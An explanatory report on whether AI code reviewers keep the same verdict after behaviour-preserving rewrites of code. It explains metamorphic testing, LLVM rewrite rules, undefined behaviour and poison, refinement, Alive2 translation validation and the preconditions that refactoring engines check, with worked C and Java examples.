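# Behaviour-preserving code rewrites and AI code reviewers: what compiler-style equivalence checking can certify

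## What is a behaviour-preserving rewrite, and why should it not change a reviewer's verdict?

A behaviour-preserving rewrite changes the text of a computer program without changing what the program does. Much of the research literature calls this a "semantics-preserving transformation". Compilers apply such rewrites whenever they optimise a program, and programmers apply them by hand to make code easier to read. Researchers also use them to test whether a machine-learning model that judges code gives the same judgement after the rewrite. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 149 papers on AI systems for code and concluded that the judgement often changes.

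That mattered less when such models were mostly research prototypes, but language models now review new software before it is used, and in some settings they can approve it. Compiler engineers have methods for showing that two programs behave alike, some of which amount to mathematical proof. Could those methods certify that a reviewer's verdict does not depend on how the code is written? A small example introduces most of the terms needed to answer this.

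### Two ways to add up a list

Here are two versions of one function in C, a language common in operating systems and network software.

```c
unsigned sum(const unsigned *v, int n) {
    unsigned total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += v[i];
    return total;
}
```

```c
unsigned sum(const unsigned *values, int count) {
    unsigned result = 0;
    int k = 0;
    while (k < count) {
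        result = result + values[k];
        k = k + 1;
    }
    return result;
}
```

Each version takes a list of whole numbers and its length, and returns the total. Both are shown above as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and for this purpose the differences between the two versions hardly matter. The compiler first translates the source code into an intermediate representation, a simplified internal language that uses tests and jumps in place of `for` and `while`, and where the names of local variables have no effect. There both versions become essentially the same loop: compare the counter with the length, add one element, advance the counter, jump back. The compiler then improves the program by applying rewrite rules. Each rule consists of a pattern, its replacement, and preconditions, which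 must hold in the surrounding code for the replacement to be safe.

People also refactor code, which means restructuring source code for human readers without changing what it does. A programmer who turned the first version into the second because colleagues found the second easier to follow would be refactoring.

The two versions are equivalent: they give the same observable results on every input. "Observable" normally covers the value a function returns and anything it writes to a file, a screen or a network. It normally leaves out how long the work took. (Compilers in fact work with refinement, a one-directional relative of equivalence under which the new program may do only what the old one was allowed to do. They need it partly because of undefined behaviour, the operations to which C gives no meaning.)

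Preconditions are easy to overlook. Suppose a third version adds up the list from the last element to the first. The order makes no difference for the whole numbers above, but it can for floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values. In the usual 64-bit format, the list 1, 1, 10,000,000,000,000,000 adds up to 10,000,000,000,000,002 from front to back. From back to front, the total is 10,000,000,000,000,000, because each 1 is added to the large number separately and lost to rounding. Reversing the order is therefore a sound rewrite for whole numbers but a bug for floating-point numbers, even though the code looks the same in both cases.

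### What goes into a reviewer and what comes out

A learned detector is a model trained to label code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, such models separate buggy from clean code, locate faults, and sort flaws by type and severity. Around 2020, researchers turned to Transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. They pre-trained a model such as CodeBERT on large collections of code, then trained it further on labelled examples from datasets such as Devign, a standard set of about 26,400 C samples. The typical detector of this kind read a single function, without the surrounding project, and labelled it vulnerable or not vulnerable.

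An AI code reviewer is a language model, alone or as an agent with tools, that comments on or approves proposed code changes. Developers submit these changes as pull requests so that others can inspect them before they enter a shared code base. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 601 review tasks from 70 Python projects, models the full job. The reviewer receives the change, its description and any linked issue reports, and returns comments and suggested revisions. Shakhabov's small experiment in *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) used a much simpler setup. The model received a length-limited rendering of the diff (the lines added and removed), had one turn and no tools, and returned at most ten findings in a fixed format.

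Commercial reviewers see and do far more than that. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, offers one called Copilot code review. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) describes an update that gave the reviewer a full set of command-line tools to build the project, run its tests and execute short scripts. By early November, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a review at the "Balanced" effort level used three reviewer models and a further model to combine their findings. Later that month, a second *Copilot code review* notice (2026) introduced previews of two features that let the reviewer read related public repositories and choose how deeply to review a change based on its complexity and risk.

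The output has also grown. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot comments on particular lines, marks each comment as high, medium or low severity, and proposes replacement code where it can. In every review, it also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve.

### How much rests on the verdict

In 2025 such an assessment could not have counted toward required approvals or blocked a merge (the step that adds a change to the main code), because Copilot always left a "Comment" review, according to GitHub's documentation from that year. GitHub changed the rule on 1 September 2026, as it announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can now let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward a repository's required approvals, as a colleague's would. The feature is a public preview and off by default, and repository administrators can restrict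 it to chosen file paths. New commits cancel the approval, so a developer who tidies up an approved change without changing what it does has to obtain a second verdict on a program that behaves the same.

The volume of code awaiting review has risen too. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents produced the first draft of more than 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share may be higher. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into production as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leadership estimated the share at more than 90 percent when scripts and experimental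 code are included.

Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub by March 2026, according to GitHub's own count in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. The Internet Security Research Group, the independent non-profit that runs the web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, recommends in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that projects have language models check all new code for vulnerabilities.

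### The requirement, stated exactly

Let f be a reviewer, p a program and t a permitted rewrite. Verdict invariance is the property that

f(t(p)) = f(p)

for every program p that the reviewer is meant to handle and every permitted rewrite t whose preconditions p satisfies. Where the equation fails for some p and t, there is a verdict flip. The property carries over to chains of rewrites. If t₁ and t₂ are both permitted, then f(t₂(t₁(p))) = f(t₁(p)) = f(p), so an invariant reviewer gives a single verdict to the whole family of programs that permitted rewrites can reach from p.

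A behaviour-preserving rewrite should not change a reviewer's verdict, mainly because many of the defects a reviewer looks for are facts about behaviour. Neither version of `sum` checks the length the caller passes, so both read past the end of the list if that length is too large. A reviewer that reports this danger in the `for` version but not the `while` version is reacting to something other than the danger.

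Code review also covers things other than behaviour, such as readability. GitHub's documentation includes a sample instruction for Copilot to "focus on readability and avoid nested ternary operators" (a ternary operator is a compact way of writing a choice between values). A reviewer that follows this instruction has to treat some equivalent programs differently, and is right to do so. The f in the equation should therefore stand for only the part of the verdict that concerns behaviour, such as whether the review reports a security flaw. An overall approval is a poor choice for f if it depends on both safety and style.

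Renaming is a harder case because names are evidence of what the author intended, and whether code is correct depends on that intention as well as on behaviour. Renaming `sum` to `average` throughout a project doesn't change how the program runs, but a competent reviewer should object because the function does not compute an average. One can respond by permitting only renamings that mislead nobody, or by stating the intention in a written specification that stays the same for both versions. Either way, somebody has to decide which rewrites to permit, because equivalence alone does not settle it.

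For a reviewer of the 2026 kind, the notation also leaves out some inputs. The verdict depends on both p and a context c, which includes the rest of the repository, the description of the change and the team's instructions, so the full requirement is f(t(p), c) = f(p, c) with c held constant. A reviewer that sets its own depth of review may also change its verdict only because it gave the rewritten version a quicker look. Since two written reviews will rarely match word for word, an auditor must first reduce each one to something comparable, such as "approve" or "do not approve", or whether it contains at least one high-severity finding. A coarser summary makes the test easier for a reviewer to pass.

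### Testing without an answer key

Checking whether a verdict is right requires knowing the right answer, and for most code nobody does. Software testers call a way of getting the right answer a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between several outputs instead of the correctness of one. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. A tester gives it "The movie is good" and then "The movie is excellent", and the two labels should be the same, or f(x₁) = f(x₂). If they differ, something is wrong, even though the tester never decided what the label should be.

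A metamorphic relation is a condition on two or more inputs and their outputs that any correct system must satisfy. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks the condition. For a code reviewer, the source input is a program, the transformation is a behaviour-preserving rewrite, and the condition is that both versions get the same verdict. Nobody has to label the program as safe or unsafe, so a tester can run the check on as much code as the budget allows.

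The tester must still know that the transformation was valid. "Excellent" is stronger praise than "good", and the example works only because a three-way label is too coarse to register the difference. Reversing the order of a floating-point sum, however, can change how a program behaves, so a change of verdict might be correct. The test is only as good as the evidence that the two programs are equivalent, and compiler engineers have methods for obtaining that evidence.

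Verdicts can also change at random, because language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Zheng and colleagues note that this may persist even under settings meant to make the output deterministic. Suppose a tester finds that 8 percent of verdicts change after rewriting. If 6 percent also change when the reviewer sees the original program a second time, most of the apparent effect could be noise. The tester therefore needs repeat runs on the original program as a baseline before attributing changes to the rewrite.

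### Invariant is not the same as accurate

A reviewer that approves everything is perfectly invariant, because f(t(p)) and f(p) are both "approve" for any p and t. It would pass any metamorphic test of the kind just described, but it is useless because it catches no defects. If 5 in every 100 changes contain a defect, it is still right 95 percent of the time.

A tester can expose it by adding a relation that requires the verdict to change. When a developer repairs a flaw, a warning about that flaw should disappear. VulnPatchPairs, one of the datasets in the survey by Wu and colleagues, suits this test because it pairs vulnerable C functions with their repaired versions. But the tester must know that the first version was flawed and the second is not, which requires some of the labelling that metamorphic testing was supposed to avoid.

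Accuracy and invariance constrain each other. Suppose the verdict is a plain yes or no on whether a program has some flaw, and the permitted rewrites never add or remove that flaw. The right answer is then the same for a program p and its rewrite t(p), so a reviewer that was right about every program would be invariant. If the verdict flips between p and t(p), exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. So if a fraction d of the pairs flip, at least d/2 of all the verdicts, counting originals and rewrites together, are wrong. A flip rate of 20 percent, for example, implies an error rate of at least 10 percent. This lower bound can be computed without knowing which programs have the flaw. The error rate may be higher, because both verdicts in a pair that did not flip may be wrong.

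A changed verdict also doesn't show which of the two verdicts was wrong. The reviewer may have missed a flaw in the original and caught it in the rewrite. Forcing the verdicts to agree could then just as well remove the correct one.

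## How do compilers establish that a rewrite is safe?

When a compiler optimises code, it produces a second program that should behave like the first. Compiler engineers have had to define "behave alike" in awkward cases, because a mistake there breaks other people's programs. Most of the evidence below concerns LLVM, an open-source compiler used for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. LLVM's Language Reference specifies its intermediate representation, and researchers have been checking LLVM's rewrite rules by machine for more than a decade.

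### The form of a rule

Compiler engineers call the pattern of a rewrite rule its left-hand side and the replacement its right-hand side. Lopes, Menendez and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, present Alive, a small language for writing such rules down and a tool for checking them. One of their examples, in ordinary notation, is

(x ⊕ −1) + C ⇒ (C − 1) − x

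where C is any constant and ⊕ is "exclusive or". Combining x with −1 in this way flips every bit of x, which gives −x − 1 in the usual binary format for signed numbers. Adding C gives C − 1 − x. The compiler can work out C − 1 in advance, so one instruction replaces two.

That rule holds for every x and every C, but many others need a precondition. Of the 417 rules in the Alive collection, 174 have one (Menendez and Nagarakatte, 2016, *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM*). A precondition usually concerns facts known at compile time, such as the value of a constant or the width of a number in bits. It may also rely on a separate analysis showing, for example, that an addition cannot overflow. The precondition must be strong enough to keep the rule from breaking programs, but no stronger, or the compiler misses chances to improve them.

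Developers' first attempts at a rewrite rule are often wrong. In August 2014, a developer proposed a rule that made a benchmark program 3.8 percent faster. Lopes and colleagues used Alive to show that the first two versions of the rule were wrong and the third was correct. The third version's precondition had six separate conditions.

Most compiler rewrites belong to a few families. **Arithmetic simplification** includes the rule above. It also replaces (x − y) + y with x, and x * 2 with x << 1, which shifts the bits of x one place to the left. AMD's *InstCombine contributor guide*, a copy of LLVM's instructions for people who add such rules, explains that the shift is usually faster and that later rules then need to look for only one form of doubling. LLVM makes some rewrites only for uniformity, such as turning "x ≤ 7" into "x < 8".

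**Constant folding** carries out a calculation during compilation if all its inputs are constants, so 60 * 60 * 24 becomes 86400. The compiler's arithmetic has to match that of the running program, including any rounding. **Dead-code removal** deletes calculations whose results the program never uses. The deleted code must have no other observable effect, so a call that also writes to a file has to stay. (Overwriting a password in memory just before a function ends may count as dead code, which is one way a correct optimisation can remove a security property.)

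**Code motion** moves a calculation to another place, often out of a loop or ahead of a test. LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour gives an example of an unsafe move. A function takes a flag c and a number v, and returns 3 / v if c is true and 0 otherwise. Dividing first and choosing the result afterwards would avoid a jump. But if c is false and v is 0, the original returns 0, while the new version divides by zero. The compiler may move the division only if it can show that v is never 0.

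**Loop changes** are the most elaborate family. A compiler may copy a loop's body several times so that the program checks less often whether to stop, or handle several list elements with one instruction (vectorisation). If a loop repeats a test whose answer never changes, the compiler may run the test once, before the loop, and choose between two simpler loops (unswitching). Unswitching can be wrong for a reason that also affects many simpler rules.

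### Undefined behaviour and poison

In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume it never happens. It may therefore replace (x + 1) > x with "true" for any signed x, since the comparison could fail only if x + 1 overflowed. Programmers often don't expect this. People used to ask LLVM's developers why a program stopped with an error signal after they turned on the optimiser. The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) traces such cases to undefined behaviour.

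LLVM's intermediate representation has several grades of undefined behaviour. The most severe is immediate undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero. A program that reaches it has no guaranteed behaviour, even before that point. If a function prints a message and then reaches undefined behaviour, the compiler may remove the printing, according to LLVM's manual.

Poison is milder than immediate undefined behaviour. It is a special value that marks the result of an operation that went wrong, such as an overflowing addition that carries LLVM's "no signed wrap" flag. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, which does no harm if the program never uses the result. But branching on a poison value is immediate undefined behaviour. Poison lets the compiler move a calculation to a point before it is clear whether the program will need the result.

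An older, related value called undef stands for any value, possibly a different one at each use. If x is undef, x * 2 is always even but x + x may be odd, because the two uses of x can have different values. LLVM now discourages undef except for reads of uninitialised memory. The freeze instruction turns either kind of bad value into an arbitrary but fixed ordinary one.

Lopes and Regehr show in *Alive2 Part 2* how easily a rule can go wrong here. Suppose a program tests x and, only if x is true, tests y. Merging the two tests into a single test of "x and y" is unsafe because the merged version uses y even when x is false. If y is poison in that case, a program with a well-defined result now has undefined behaviour. Unswitching has the same problem when the loop runs zero times, because the new version makes a test that the original never reached. Freezing y (or, for unswitching, the repeated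 condition) repairs the rule, though too many freezes can block other optimisations and slow programs down.

### Refinement

The relation that a correct rewrite must satisfy is refinement. For a rule without memory operations, Lopes and colleagues define it in three clauses, which must hold for every input that meets the precondition:

1. If the original has no undefined behaviour, neither does the replacement.
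2. If the original has no undefined behaviour and its result is not poison, the replacement's result is not poison.
3. Under the same two conditions, the replacement gives the same result as the original.

Where undef allows the original several results, the replacement may give any of those but no others. Alive2, a later tool for comparing whole functions, uses the same clauses and adds conditions for undef and for memory. If poison simply counts as undefined, the definition fits on one line, which Menendez and Nagarakatte write as

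φ ∧ δₛ ⇒ δₜ ∧ ιₛ = ιₜ

for all inputs. Here φ is the precondition, δₛ and δₜ mean that the original and the replacement are defined, and ιₛ and ιₜ are their results.

When the original is undefined, the formula places no constraint on the replacement, and compilers use this freedom constantly. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of adding two C variables of type `int`. C guarantees the mathematical answer only within a range that may be as narrow as −32,767 to 32,767. LLVM's intermediate representation typically widens this to about two billion in either direction. The processor gives an answer in every case, because results outside its range wrap around to the other end. Each stage of compilation defines cases that the previous stage left undefined, so a checker that required equivalence would reject this ordinary compilation as faulty.

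### A worked example: (x * 2) / 2

A rule that replaces (x * 2) / 2 with x is wrong for signed 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, if overflow wraps around. At x = 50, both expressions give 50. At x = 100, doubling gives 200, which is too large and wraps to 200 − 256 = −56. Halving that gives −28, but the replacement gives 100. The rule fails for all 128 values of x outside the range −64 to 63.

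If overflow is undefined, the original has no defined result at x = 100, so the replacement may give anything there, including 100. δₛ is then true only when x lies between −64 and 63, and both results are x for those values, so the rule is correct.

The reverse rule replaces x, which is defined for every value, with (x * 2) / 2. This rule fails because the replacement overflows at x = 100, so a program that used to give 100 now has no defined result.

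| Treatment of overflow | (x * 2) / 2 ⇒ x | x ⇒ (x * 2) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wraps around | Wrong: −28 becomes 100 | Wrong: 100 becomes −28 |
| Undefined | Correct | Wrong: 100 becomes undefined |
| Either, with precondition −64 ≤ x ≤ 63 | Correct | Correct |

A rule of this kind once caused a bug in LLVM. It simplified a left shift followed by a division, on the reasoning that shifting left by three places multiplies by 8 and so cancels a division by 8. Lopes and colleagues report Alive's counterexample, which uses 4-bit numbers. A signed 4-bit number goes up to 7, and the bit pattern for 8 means −8. With x = −1, the original therefore computes −8 / −8 = 1, while the replacement gives −1.

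Because refinement is one-way, a correct optimisation can remove a hazard that a code reviewer would be right to flag. When overflow is undefined, (x * 2) / 2 contains a hazard that plain x does not, so a reviewer that warns about the longer expression and approves the shorter one is right both times. A fair test of verdict invariance would need refinement in both directions, so that the two programs are defined on the same inputs and produce the same results on all of them.

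Alive2 has an option to check a rewrite in both directions. Lopes and Regehr demonstrate it on a function that divides x by y and a second version that returns 8888 when y is 0. Replacing the plain division with the second version passes, because division by zero was already undefined. The reverse replacement fails, and Alive2 gives y = 0 as the counterexample.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

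One way to ensure that a compiler respects refinement is to prove it once for all programs. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof, which its developers wrote and checked in the proof assistant Coq. The proof gives a very strong guarantee, but according to Lopes and colleagues, this approach requires writing a new compiler and many person-years of proof work. Changing the compiler also means redoing the proof, and LLVM had about 2.6 million lines of C++ and hundreds of active contributors in 2021.

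Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking every run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler correct. An analyser receives the program before and after translation and produces either a proof that the translation is a refinement of the original or a counterexample. A separate proof checker, simple enough for a person to verify almost by reading it, then confirms the proof. Pnueli and colleagues applied the method to a compiler that translates Signal, a language for control systems, into C. A Signal program computes all its values together at each tick of a clock, while the C program works through a list of steps. They therefore compared the two programs at one point in the C program's main loop, where its variables should match those of the Signal program.

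Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, extended the idea to the GNU C compiler by comparing the intermediate representation before and after each optimisation pass. The validator gets no hints from the compiler, so it has to infer what changed. It looks for pairs of matching points in the two versions of the program, and for equations between their variables that hold whenever execution reaches those points.

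Necula's own example shows how this deals with loops. The original loop stores g * i + 3 at position i of an array, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The optimised loop avoids the multiplication by keeping a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g in each round. The equation to prove is r = g * i + 3 at the start of every round. It holds at first, when i = 0 and r = 3. If it holds in one round, then in the next round i has become i + 1 and r has become r + g, and

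g * (i + 1) + 3 = (g * i + 3) + g = r + g,

so it still holds. By induction, the two loops store the same values however many rounds they run. The argument assumes that writing to the array never overwrites g. A write past the end of the array could do exactly that, but C compilers assume it away as undefined behaviour, and the validator makes the same assumption.

Necula's prototype checked the compiler as it compiled itself and the Linux kernel, and made compilation about four times slower. For some optimisations it raised false alarms on about 10 percent of functions, because it could not verify some correct changes. Other validators cover a compiler from end to end. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) reports that one of these checked three embedded programs, the largest with 74,000 lines of C, in under ten seconds with no false alarms. The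 programs allocated no memory dynamically, and the compiler optimised them only lightly.

Translation validation has an advantage over a proved compiler for testing code reviewers. CompCert's proof covers only the translations that CompCert performs, but a validator compares two programs regardless of their origin. In principle, it could check a rewrite by a programmer, a refactoring tool or a language model.

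### One Alive2 check, step by step

In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a validator that checks whether one function in LLVM's intermediate representation refines another. They designed it to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some bugs as a result.

Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues (2026), in *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine*, walk through a small check. The original function divides an unsigned 32-bit number by 8192. The optimised function shifts its bits 13 places to the right. Alive2 translates both into formulas about strings of 32 bits. It then passes a question to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The question is whether any x exists for which the two results differ:

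∃x : x ÷ 8192 ≠ x >> 13

The solver establishes that no counterexample exists, because 8192 is 2¹³. Alive2 then prints "Transformation seems to be correct!" This result covers all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, although the solver does not test them one at a time.

If the original divides by 1 instead of 8192, the solver finds a counterexample, x = 1, for which the original returns 1 and the optimised function returns 0. Anyone can confirm this by hand, without trusting Alive2 or the solver.

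A full check consists of up to seven questions of this kind. Alive2 first checks that some input can satisfy the preconditions, because otherwise the remaining checks would all succeed and prove nothing. It then checks whether the optimised function can have undefined behaviour, return poison or return undef where the original cannot. It also checks whether the two functions return on the same inputs, whether their results agree, and whether they leave memory in a compatible state.

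### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests, the small examples developers use to check that each optimisation works. About 36,000 functions in the suite test rewrites of the intermediate representation. LLVM was passing these tests but could still have bugs, because a typical test only checks that the output has the expected form, such as containing a shift instruction. Alive2 checks the output against the original for every input within its limits.

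The run found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail whenever an external tool is present. The largest group, 43, came from optimisations that are incorrect when a value is undef. The team traced the causes and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by the time the paper appeared.

One of the bugs involved vectorisation. LLVM had regrouped the sum a + b + c + d as (a + c) + (b + d) and kept the flag that makes overflow poison. If the 8-bit values are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the running total never exceeds 100 when they are added from left to right, but in the new grouping a + c is 200, which overflows.

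Some disagreements were about what the intermediate representation means. A proof of refinement depends on an agreed meaning for each instruction, and even a mature compiler like LLVM did not fully have one. Its Language Reference was vague about how select, an instruction that chooses between two values, treats poison. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible readings and found that different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. As a result, the compiler had turned some correct programs into faulty ones. The team settled such questions with LLVM's developers, and the work led to eight patches to the Language Reference. The team wrote five of them and contributed advice or ideas to the other three.

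Alive2 has since become part of LLVM development. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) describes it as the tool developers rely on to show that a new optimisation is correct. According to AMD's copy of the LLVM contributor guide, anyone proposing a rule should include at least one Alive2 proof, and should prove the general rule instead of a single instance. The guide's example replaces the signed test x / C < x with x > 0. A proof for C = 123 would succeed but would not cover any other constant. The general proof fails until the developer adds the precondition that C is not 1.

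### The limits of Alive2

Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times and checking only the runs that finish within that number, so it misses bugs that appear only in later iterations. Most optimisations need at least two copies, but vectorisation may need 64. Necula's induction has no such limit, but it works only when the validator can find the right equations.

Alive2 also does not check optimisations that span multiple functions, such as inlining, where the compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body.

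Alive2 is also restricted to checking a rule at specific bit widths, such as 32 bits, so a general rule may need many separate checks. Bhat and colleagues give an example with three widths, each from 1 to 64 bits. Checking all 262,144 combinations would take Alive2 18.5 hours. Their new method covers them all in a single check that takes one second, but it does not yet support floating-point numbers or the flags that make overflow produce poison.

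When a check takes too long, the contributor guide suggests trying narrower numbers, such as 8-bit ones. But a proof at one width may not hold at another. *Alive2*, a set of slides by Lopes and Regehr for LLVM developers, warns that a rule correct at 32 bits may be wrong at 1 bit. A signed 1-bit number can only be 0 or −1, so the constant 1 does not exist at that width.

Complete applications are much harder to check than unit tests. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the database SQLite and the compression tool gzip, and gave the solver one minute per question. The compiler's passes produced roughly 24,000 pairs in which the function had changed. Alive2 proved about 22 percent of these correct and found a violation in 0.3 percent. About 53 percent used features that Alive2 did not support, 22 percent ran out of time and 2 percent ran out of memory. Raising the time limit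 to five minutes increased the number of pairs proved correct by less than 5 percent. These figures date from 2021 and are a poor guide to how many pairs Alive2 could prove today, but they show how much results on small tests can differ from results on real programs.

Alive2's developers tested it on 36 randomly chosen reports of known LLVM bugs, and it detected 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop, one appeared only after about 65,000 iterations of a loop, and five were missed because Alive2 simplifies how it represents memory. While building Alive2, the developers also found six bugs that could make Z3, the solver it uses, give incorrect answers.

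### Why some pairs get no answer

Better engineering can reduce the number of program pairs a checker leaves undecided, but Necula notes that program equivalence is undecidable, so no checker can decide every pair.

No checker can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. If one could, it could also tell whether any program q ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The checker would compare two programs that each receive a whole number n of any size. The first runs q for n steps and returns 1 if q has finished by then and 0 if it has not. The second always returns 0. The two are equivalent exactly when q never finishes. Testing larger and larger values of n does not help, because q might finish one step after the last value tested.

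Alive2 avoids this obstacle by limiting loops, which makes its version of the problem decidable. Lopes and Regehr add in the comments below their article that even this version is often intractable in practice, so the solver runs out of time. Common causes are floating-point arithmetic, division of wide numbers and complicated uses of memory. A person can sometimes supply a proof that a solver cannot find. Researchers now also use language models to write proofs for a proof checker, as in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026).

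A check can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. If there is no answer, the two programs may be equivalent or may differ on some input, and the result isn't evidence for either. LLVM's contributor guide tells developers to submit a proof even if it timed out, and human reviewers then judge the rule. But someone collecting verified pairs to test an AI code reviewer has to leave out the undecided ones, because the reviewer might be right to give the two programs different verdicts.

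## How do refactoring tools keep behaviour unchanged?

A refactoring tool changes source code that programmers will go on reading and editing, so it has to keep names meaningful, move comments along with the code they describe, and leave the rest of the file as it was. A compiler can drop names, comments and layout because only a processor will read its output. As Opdyke explained in *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992), a refactoring can be safe and still make the design worse, so a person has to decide which refactorings to apply, even though a tool can check them.

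Most programmers refactor through menu commands in a development environment, such as Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA or NetBeans for Java. Each of these contains a refactoring engine. *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The engine checks that the selected code suits the command, prompts the programmer for any input it needs, such as a new name, checks the remaining preconditions, and then edits the code. If a precondition fails, the engine shows a warning or an error message.

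These preconditions can involve much more code than a compiler's. An arithmetic rule in LLVM depends on a few neighbouring instructions, but renaming one function can change every file that calls it.

### Renaming a variable

To rename a variable, a tool finds its declaration and every reference to it, then replaces the name in each place. It has to search the variable's scope, the part of the program where the variable is visible. The main difficulty is that the new name may already be in use there.

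```c
int price = 100;

int total(int tax) {
    return price + tax;
}
```

Here `total(20)` returns 120. Suppose a programmer renames `tax` to `price`, and the tool only replaces the text. The last line becomes `return price + price`. The program still compiles, but `total(20)` now returns 40. The parameter shadows, or hides, the global variable of the same name, and has captured a reference that used to mean the global variable.

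Capture can also happen in the other direction. Schäfer (2010), in *Specification, Implementation and Verification of Refactorings*, gives a Java program in which a variable y holds 23. Nested code prints y and also has its own variable x, which holds 42. When Eclipse renamed y to x, the program printed 42 instead of 23. A tool therefore needs to check both whether the renamed variable would hide another one that the code uses and whether another variable would hide the renamed one.

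Refusing every renaming that causes a collision would be safe but would block many useful ones. In Java, an object's variable also has a longer name, such as `this.x`, which still works when another variable hides the short one. In a simple case, Schäfer found that IntelliJ switched to the longer name, while Eclipse and NetBeans refused the renaming. A local variable has only its short name, so a tool should refuse the renaming in the example with 23 and 42.

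Checks on scopes cannot solve the problem of reflection, which lets a running Java program look up a class, a function or an object's variable by a name held as text. If a tool renames class A to B, a line that looks up "A" will fail when it runs. The program may assemble the text as it runs, so the old name need not appear anywhere in the source code. To guarantee unchanged behaviour, a tool would have to refuse to rename anything in a program that uses reflection. Schäfer considered that impractical because popular Java frameworks depend on reflection. None of the major refactoring engines handled reflection systematically at the time.

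### Extracting a function

Extracting a function moves a group of statements into a new function and puts a call in their place. Take the first version of `sum` from the start of this report, and extract the line that adds one element to the total:

```c
unsigned add_item(unsigned total, unsigned item) {
    total += item;
    return total;
}

unsigned sum(const unsigned *v, int n) {
    unsigned total = 0;
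    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total = add_item(total, v[i]);
    return total;
}
```

The tool has to work out which values the new function takes in and which it returns, and Schäfer gives a rule for each. A variable becomes a parameter if the extracted code reads a value assigned to the variable earlier. The new function must return a variable's value if the extracted code changes it and later code reads the change. `total` meets both conditions, since each round of the loop reads what the previous round wrote. C gives a function copies of the numbers passed to it, so if `add_item` did not return the new total, `sum` would return 0 for every list.

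A Java method returns only one value, so a refactoring engine may refuse to extract code into a new method when later code needs two variables that the extracted code changes. It can also reject a safe extraction. In one of Schäfer's examples, the extracted code changes two variables, but it always throws an exception right after changing one of them, which skips the code that would have read that variable. Eclipse rejected the extraction because it did not detect this.

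Extracting code that contains an early exit can also change behaviour. Schäfer describes a function that returns immediately if its input is 23 and otherwise prints the input. If a tool moves the test and its `return` statement into a new function, the `return` exits only the new function, and the original function goes on to print 23. Refusing to extract any code containing `return` would be too strict, because the extraction is safe when the selected code runs to the end of the original function. The tool only needs to check that every statement is still followed by the same next step.

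The order of evaluation matters as well. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in IntelliJ's command for extracting a function. The original code read the first element of a list only if a condition was true, and otherwise printed "ok". In the example, the condition was false and the list was empty. With one option turned on, IntelliJ made the first element an argument of the new function. Java evaluates arguments before a call begins, so the refactored program tried to read the missing element and stopped with an error. This is the same mistake as moving a division ahead of the test that protects it, the unsafe move described in LLVM's manual. Even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the first report of the bug, although the mistake is easy to see in a few lines of code.

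### From preconditions to dependencies

Opdyke pioneered the use of preconditions in refactoring. Opdyke's thesis defines 26 small refactorings for C++, each with its own preconditions, and builds larger ones out of them. It defines two versions of a program as equivalent if running them from their main function with the same inputs gives the same outputs, including side effects.

Opdyke also lists seven properties that refactorings easily break. A compiler can detect violations of six of them, such as two classes with the same name. The seventh is that references and operations must keep their meaning, and a compiler may miss violations of it. In Opdyke's example, a class contains a call to F1, a function it inherits from a more general class. Someone then renames another function in the class from F2 to F1. The program still compiles, but the call now reaches the renamed function instead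 of the inherited one.

Most of Opdyke's preconditions are simple to check, but a few are undecidable in general, so a tool has to use a cautious approximation. Opdyke's thesis also covers only part of C++. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025), Tokuda and Batory later showed that the preconditions were not enough to guarantee unchanged behaviour.

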